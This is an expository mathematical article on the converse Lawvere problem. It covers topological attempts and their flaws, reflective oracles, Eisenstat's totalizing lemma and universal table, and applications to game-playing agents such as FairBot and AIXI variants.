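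Even a correct proof of McCallum's theorem would leave part of the two-variable question open, because the theorem covers only spaces X for which [0,1]^X has a suitable topology. The October 2026 edition of Higuchi's survey mentions the impossibility claim but does not reproduce the proof. Nobody appears to have published a repair of the proof or a solution to either of Garrabrant's problems.

### The same points with two topologies

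The positive claim uses two spaces, A′ and A″, whose points are the bit strings of length ω₁. A basic open set in A′ consists of all strings that begin with a given countable string, while one in A″ consists of all strings with given values at finitely many positions. McCallum claims that for every space Y in a class that includes all closed balls, there is a continuous surjection g: A′ → Y^A″ that satisfies an extra condition, and that Brouwer's theorem follows.

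Without the extra condition, such a surjection is easy to find. A continuous function from A″ to [0,1] depends on only countably many bits, so there are as many of these functions as real numbers. Grouping the points of A′ by their first ω bits, those at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, divides A′ into as many clopen pieces as there are real numbers. We can assign a function to each piece so that every function is used, and let g send each point to the function assigned to its piece. Then g is surjective, and it is continuous because it is constant on each piece. McCallum also reads a function's code from the beginning of a string, but uses a more elaborate coding scheme.

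The same construction works with the circle in place of [0,1], and the circle has rotations without fixed points. The surjection alone therefore can't imply Brouwer's theorem, so a proof must also use the extra condition.

Lawvere's proof needs a continuous diagonal. It applies φ to the diagonal d(x) = g(x)(x) and requires the result to be one of the functions that g represents, all of which are continuous on A″. The diagonal is automatically continuous on A′, but it may not be continuous on A″, which has fewer open sets. McCallum's generalisation of Lawvere's theorem therefore requires a family of functions on A′, including d, to be continuous on A″. Higuchi calls this a descent condition and notes that a continuous surjection does not guarantee it.

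No surjection can meet the condition with these two spaces. A″ is compact and has a base of clopen sets, so it is strongly zero-dimensional, and the clopen-set argument shows that d can't be continuous on A″ when Y = [0,1]. No surjection works for a closed ball of dimension at least one either, because the ball has a retraction onto a line segment, which would turn a solution for the ball into one for the interval.

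The preprint misses this because it restates the condition without involving the diagonal. The restatement requires that, for every open subset U of Y, the set of points x for which g(x) takes some value in U be open in both topologies. Whether x belongs to this set depends on the values of g(x) at all inputs, but the diagonal uses only the value of g(x) at x.

The restated condition can be satisfied even for the circle. Let the first ω bits of x choose a nonempty compact subset K of the circle, and let the next ω bits choose a continuous function from A″ whose image is K. The first choice can be continuous and reach every K, because the nonempty compact subsets of the circle form a compact metric space, and every nonempty compact metric space is a continuous image of the Cantor set. Whether g(x) takes a value in U then depends only on K, and the points x for which it does form an open set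 in A″. Every continuous function from A″ to the circle still appears, so the restated condition can't imply that maps have fixed points.

A different pair of topologies does give a surjection with a continuous diagonal. Let A″ be the unit square with its usual topology, and let A′ be the same points with the discrete topology. For any continuous q from the square to [0,1] and any fixed y, the map x ↦ q(x,y) has a fixed point, so q(x,y) = x at as many points (x,y) as there are real numbers. There are also only that many functions q, so we can list them transfinitely and assign each one such a point that isn't already assigned to an earlier function. Let g send that point to q, and send every leftover point (x,y) to the constant function with value x. Then g is a continuous surjection, and its diagonal is d(x,y) = x, which is continuous on the square.

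This pair has the property that Lawvere's proof requires, but it doesn't give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the construction already uses the one-dimensional case. It also doesn't help with agents. In the discrete topology no two agents are close, so any assignment of policies to agents meets the requirement that similar agents have similar policies.

### Policies with limited computing time

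McCallum's space of strings has 2^ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the number of countable ordinals, and according to the preprint it may be too big for practical use. The preprint proposes smaller versions that limit the complexity of agents and policies. One uses well-orderings, which are orderings in which every nonempty subset has a least element. The length of a well-ordering is an ordinal, and α is the least countable ordinal that is not the length of any well-ordering computable in polynomial time. In the forum post, McCallum claimed that agents given by computable strings of length α could carry out every policy computable in polynomial time, but that these agents could not all be computable in polynomial time.

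Mennen replied that the time limit doesn't make α any smaller: α equals ω₁^CK, the Church–Kleene ordinal, which is the least ordinal that is not the length of any computable well-ordering. His proof gives the numbers being compared longer labels, so that the computation is allowed more time. He starts with any computable well-ordering of the natural numbers and defines t(n) as the longest time needed to compare n with a number no greater than n. He then replaces n with the pair (n, t(n)), coded as a single number. If numbers are written in unary, so that their length equals their size, the new label is long enough for the comparison to take only polynomial time in its length. The numbers that don't code such a pair go at the beginning, in their usual order. They add a sequence of length at most ω, which doesn't change the length of a well-ordering of length ω² or more.

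Mennen concluded that this made the claim about α "vacuous". McCallum agreed that it might make the observations about computational complexity less interesting, and added the correction to the post and the preprint.

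## What changes if functions must be computable with a reflective oracle?

Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (30 November 2017) answers a version of Garrabrant's two questions in which computability replaces continuity. The points of X become the natural numbers, each the index of a program. Row i of the table lists the probabilities that program i outputs 1 on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on.

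With ordinary programs, no computable function f(i,n) that is defined for all i and n can have every computable function from N to N as one of its rows. If one did, g(n) = f(n,n) + 1 would be computable too, so it would be row p for some p, and f(p,p) would equal f(p,p) + 1. This argument doesn't rule out a universal Turing machine, which can run any program i on any input n, because Turing machines, the standard model of programs, can run forever. If f(i,n) is the universal machine's output, the program for f(n,n) + 1 never halts on its own index. In the terms of Lawvere's theorem, "undefined" is a fixed point of adding 1.

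That escape doesn't work for agents, because a policy has to produce an action. If two programs predict each other by simulation, each waits forever for the other to finish. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a given program halts, doesn't solve this. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it lets a program predict ordinary programs, but in general not other programs that use the same oracle. They instead propose an oracle that answers some questions at random.

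### An oracle that can toss a coin

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins and query an oracle O. The oracle answers 0 or 1, possibly at random, and repeated queries get independent answers. Let a be the probability that program i outputs 1 on input n, and b the probability that it outputs 0. These can add up to less than 1, because the program might run forever. A query consists of i, n and a rational threshold p. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

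- it answers 1 whenever a > p, and
- it answers 0 whenever b > 1 − p.

In all other cases, it may give either answer or randomise. If the program always outputs 0 or 1, then b = 1 − a, so the oracle's answer shows whether a is above or below p and is unconstrained only when a = p. The program in the query may itself call O.

A reflective oracle avoids a liar paradox because it may answer randomly when the probability it is asked about equals the threshold. Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, and L would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, and L would always output 1. The probability is therefore exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein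 (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that this holds for every reflective oracle. In effect, L applies a map that jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and has no fixed point, but the oracle's random answers fill in the jump and make 1/2 a fixed point.

Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. The theorem applies to a map F that assigns to each point of a compact convex set a nonempty, closed, convex subset of that set. If the graph of F is closed, some point x belongs to F(x).

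In their proof, a point is a pair of infinite lists of guesses. One list has the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other has the probability that each program outputs 1. F maps each point to a set of revised points. If a program's next step is to halt, its new guess is its output. If the next step is to toss a coin or call the oracle, its new guess is the weighted average of the guesses for the two ways it could continue. For a query, the new guess is 1 if the guessed probability for the program it asks about is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. F must allow this whole range for its graph to be closed. If a point belongs to the set F assigns to it, its two lists are consistent, and the first defines a reflective oracle.

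### Making every program halt

Most of the work in Eisenstat's proofs is done by a "totalizing lemma". It provides a computable procedure τ that turns any program i into a program τ(i) that outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1 on every input. Each of the two outputs is at least as likely for τ(i) as for i. The new program never runs the old one. It carries out a binary search, starting with the interval from 0 to 1:

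1. Query the oracle about program i, with the midpoint of the current interval as the threshold, and toss a fair coin.
2. On heads, output the oracle's answer and halt.
3. On tails, keep the lower half of the interval if the answer was 0 and the upper half if it was 1, then return to step 1.

For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the first five rounds go as follows.

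| Threshold | Oracle's answer | Chance of halting in this round | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, with output 0 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4, with output 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 1/8, with output 0 | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 1/16, with output 0 | 1/4 to 5/16 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 1/32, with output 1 | 9/32 to 5/16 |

So far, output 1 has accumulated a probability of 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, the lower end of the interval, and output 0 has accumulated 11/16, which is 1 minus the upper end. Later rounds divide the remaining 1/32, the width of the interval, between the two outputs. The oracle's answers are the binary digits of 0.3, so the total for output 1 converges to 0.3.

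The same argument proves the lemma in general. The oracle can answer 1 at a threshold l only if b ≤ 1 − l, and it can answer 0 at a threshold u only if a ≤ u. So if the interval shrinks to a point x, then a ≤ x and b ≤ 1 − x. When the oracle randomises, x may differ from run to run, but the inequalities hold for every x and therefore for the average.

If program i never halts, a and b are both 0, and the oracle may answer every query about it in any way. τ(i) still halts, because it has a 1/2 chance of stopping in each round, but its probability of outputting 1 depends entirely on the oracle. If i instead outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, τ(i) outputs 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 1.

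### One table for all oracle-computable functions

A function g: N → [0,1] is O-computable if some program with access to O always halts, and on input n outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). By Eisenstat's Theorem 1, a single O-computable table contains all of these functions as rows. Row i is the function f(i), where f(i)(n) is the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. A program that takes i and n and runs τ(i) on n computes the whole table. If program i computes g, the lemma gives f(i)(n) ≥ g(n) and 1 − f(i)(n) ≥ 1 − g(n) for every n. Therefore f(i)(n) = g(n), so g is row i.

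The flipped diagonal 1 − f(n)(n) is also O-computable, so it is row p for some p. Then f(p)(p) = 1 − f(p)(p), so f(p)(p) = 1/2, the same value as L.

Theorem 3 is the ubiquitous version. Let e be any other O-computable table. From any i we can compute a program s(i) that, on input n, outputs 1 with probability e(i)(n) and 0 otherwise. Since s is computable, Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program i that behaves exactly like s(i). This program always halts with output 0 or 1, so τ doesn't change its probabilities. The two tables therefore have the same row i, with f(i)(n) = e(i)(n) for every n.

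If we choose e(i)(n) = f(n)(i), this row belongs to FairBot, which treats each opponent as the opponent treats it. FairBot's program runs τ(n) on its own index i. When the opponent is another copy of FairBot, τ queries the oracle about FairBot instead of running it, so the program halts. The oracle's answers then determine how likely the two copies are to cooperate, which FairBot's definition leaves open.

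### Brouwer's theorem from a reflective oracle

Theorem 2 is Brouwer's theorem. Let φ be a continuous map from the m-dimensional cube to itself. The proof adapts Lawvere's:

1. Encode φ in an ordinary oracle that records, for each box with rational corners, each coordinate and each rational interval, whether φ keeps that coordinate within the interval throughout the box. Programs with this oracle can compute φ.
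2. Construct a reflective oracle O for programs that can also use the first oracle.
3. Treat each natural number i as a code for m programs. Their m rows in the table f together form a function F(i) from N to the cube.
4. Let g(n) = φ(F(n)(n)). Each coordinate of g is O-computable, so it is a row of f. If i codes these m rows, then F(i) = g, and therefore g(i) = φ(F(i)(i)) = φ(g(i)).

So g(i) is a fixed point of φ. Eisenstat calls the derivation circular, because step 2 relies on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. Leike and colleagues give a second construction of a reflective oracle, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because they use the first existence proof to show that it succeeds. A new proof of Brouwer's theorem along these lines would need an independent reason to believe that reflective oracles exist.

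The construction passes the circle test because Kakutani's theorem needs the possible values to form a convex set, as they do for the interval and the cube but not for the circle.

### An answer "in spirit"

Eisenstat claims to answer the converse Lawvere problem only "in spirit" and says that the topological questions remain open. The points here are program indices, which are countable, and a converse Lawvere space must be uncountable, so no topology on these points would make one. The table represents only the O-computable functions, of which there are countably many. For studying agents that reason about one another, Eisenstat finds the computable version equally satisfying.

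A commenter on Eisenstat's post asked why it didn't use the standard name "utm property", after the universal Turing machine. Eisenstat agreed that the theorem establishes this property, and said a small group of researchers had come to use "converse Lawvere" for the problem about the interval. He added that he had not exactly defined a category. Lawvere's theorem is about cartesian closed categories, in which the maps from one object to another themselves form an object. Eisenstat expected that something like the effective topos, in which every function from N to N is computable, would provide such a category for O-computable maps, but he left this to future work.

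A few months earlier, Bauer (2017) had applied Lawvere's theorem inside the effective topos in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*. In ordinary set theory, N maps onto B^N only if B has a single element, which makes the theorem trivial. Bauer (2026) cites it in *Classically laughable theorems* as an example of a theorem that has content only in other kinds of mathematics. In the effective topos he finds many larger B, which are partially ordered sets with a least element and limits of increasing sequences.

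The interval with its usual topology can't be one of Bauer's examples. His axioms include countable choice, which is enough for Cantor's proof that N does not map onto [0,1], so N can't map onto [0,1]^N either. In Bauer and Hanson's later topos, countable choice fails, and Miller's sequence provides such a surjection.

A reflective oracle also gives a sequence that, like Miller's, contains every number in [0,1] that a single program can compute from whichever description of the sequence it is given. The proof uses a theorem about prediction. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies the class of all hypotheses that programs with a reflective oracle can compute, where a hypothesis assigns a probability to the next bit after every finite string of bits. Kusum constructs a predictor in this class whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis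 in it. After each of the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on, the predictor stores a probability p from one of the hypotheses by making its forecast 1/3 + p/3. No infinite sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so storing the probabilities changes at most one forecast along any sequence.

Kusum also proves that if one program can compute a hypothesis from every description of the forecasts, then that hypothesis is in the class. Now suppose that one program computes a number x from every description of a list of all the stored probabilities. We can read the list off the forecasts, so the hypothesis "each bit is 1 with probability x" is in the class. Its probabilities are all on the list, so x is too. Kusum doesn't mention Miller's sequence, but the list's similarity to it suggests that Bauer and Hanson's method could provide the cartesian closed setting that Eisenstat wanted.

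### Agents that share an oracle

Six weeks before Eisenstat's post, Garrabrant suggested that reflective oracles may offer all the hoped-for benefits of a ubiquitous converse Lawvere space except simplicity. Using them requires dealing with computability and with hemicontinuity, the form of continuity that Kakutani's theorem requires of set-valued maps.

Fallenstein and colleagues had already used the oracles to build agents. To choose between two actions, an agent makes one query, which asks whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program is designed to do so exactly when the second action has the higher expected utility. The agent then takes the action given by the oracle's answer. When several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes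 the agents play it. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the choice of oracle, so the theory doesn't predict it.

Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. A program can produce approximations that converge to this oracle's answer probabilities, although it can't determine how close they are. Their algorithm lists all queries and builds partial oracles, which answer the first k queries with probabilities that are multiples of 2^−k. It checks each partial oracle for consistency by running the relevant programs for k steps. There are finitely many partial oracles for each k, and the algorithm searches the tree of their extensions. Because this oracle is limit-computable, programs can't use reflective oracles to decide in general whether other programs halt. If they could, a program could compute this oracle's answer probabilities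 instead of querying it, and then do the opposite with certainty.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to programs with more than two possible outputs and applies it to the "grain of truth" problem. Players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give the others' true strategies positive probability. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. As in Theorem 1, a binary search completes every program, so one list covers the whole class. Players who don't know which game they are in can follow limit-computable strategies from this class and converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game.

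With a limit-computable oracle, all of these strategies are limit-computable, and they include every computable strategy and some uncomputable ones. Other oracles can be much more powerful. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, because when a program never halts, an oracle can complete it in any way. They leave open whether any uncomputable distribution is computable with every reflective oracle.

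Reflective oracles also appear in work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which in its original form can't treat itself as part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the version with a reflective oracle because it is limit-computable, which means one can stop its algorithm at any time and get a provisional answer. But this version still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

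Wyeth and colleagues' results require all players to use the same oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different probabilities that two copies of FairBot cooperate, and each can be correct about the programs that use it. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.
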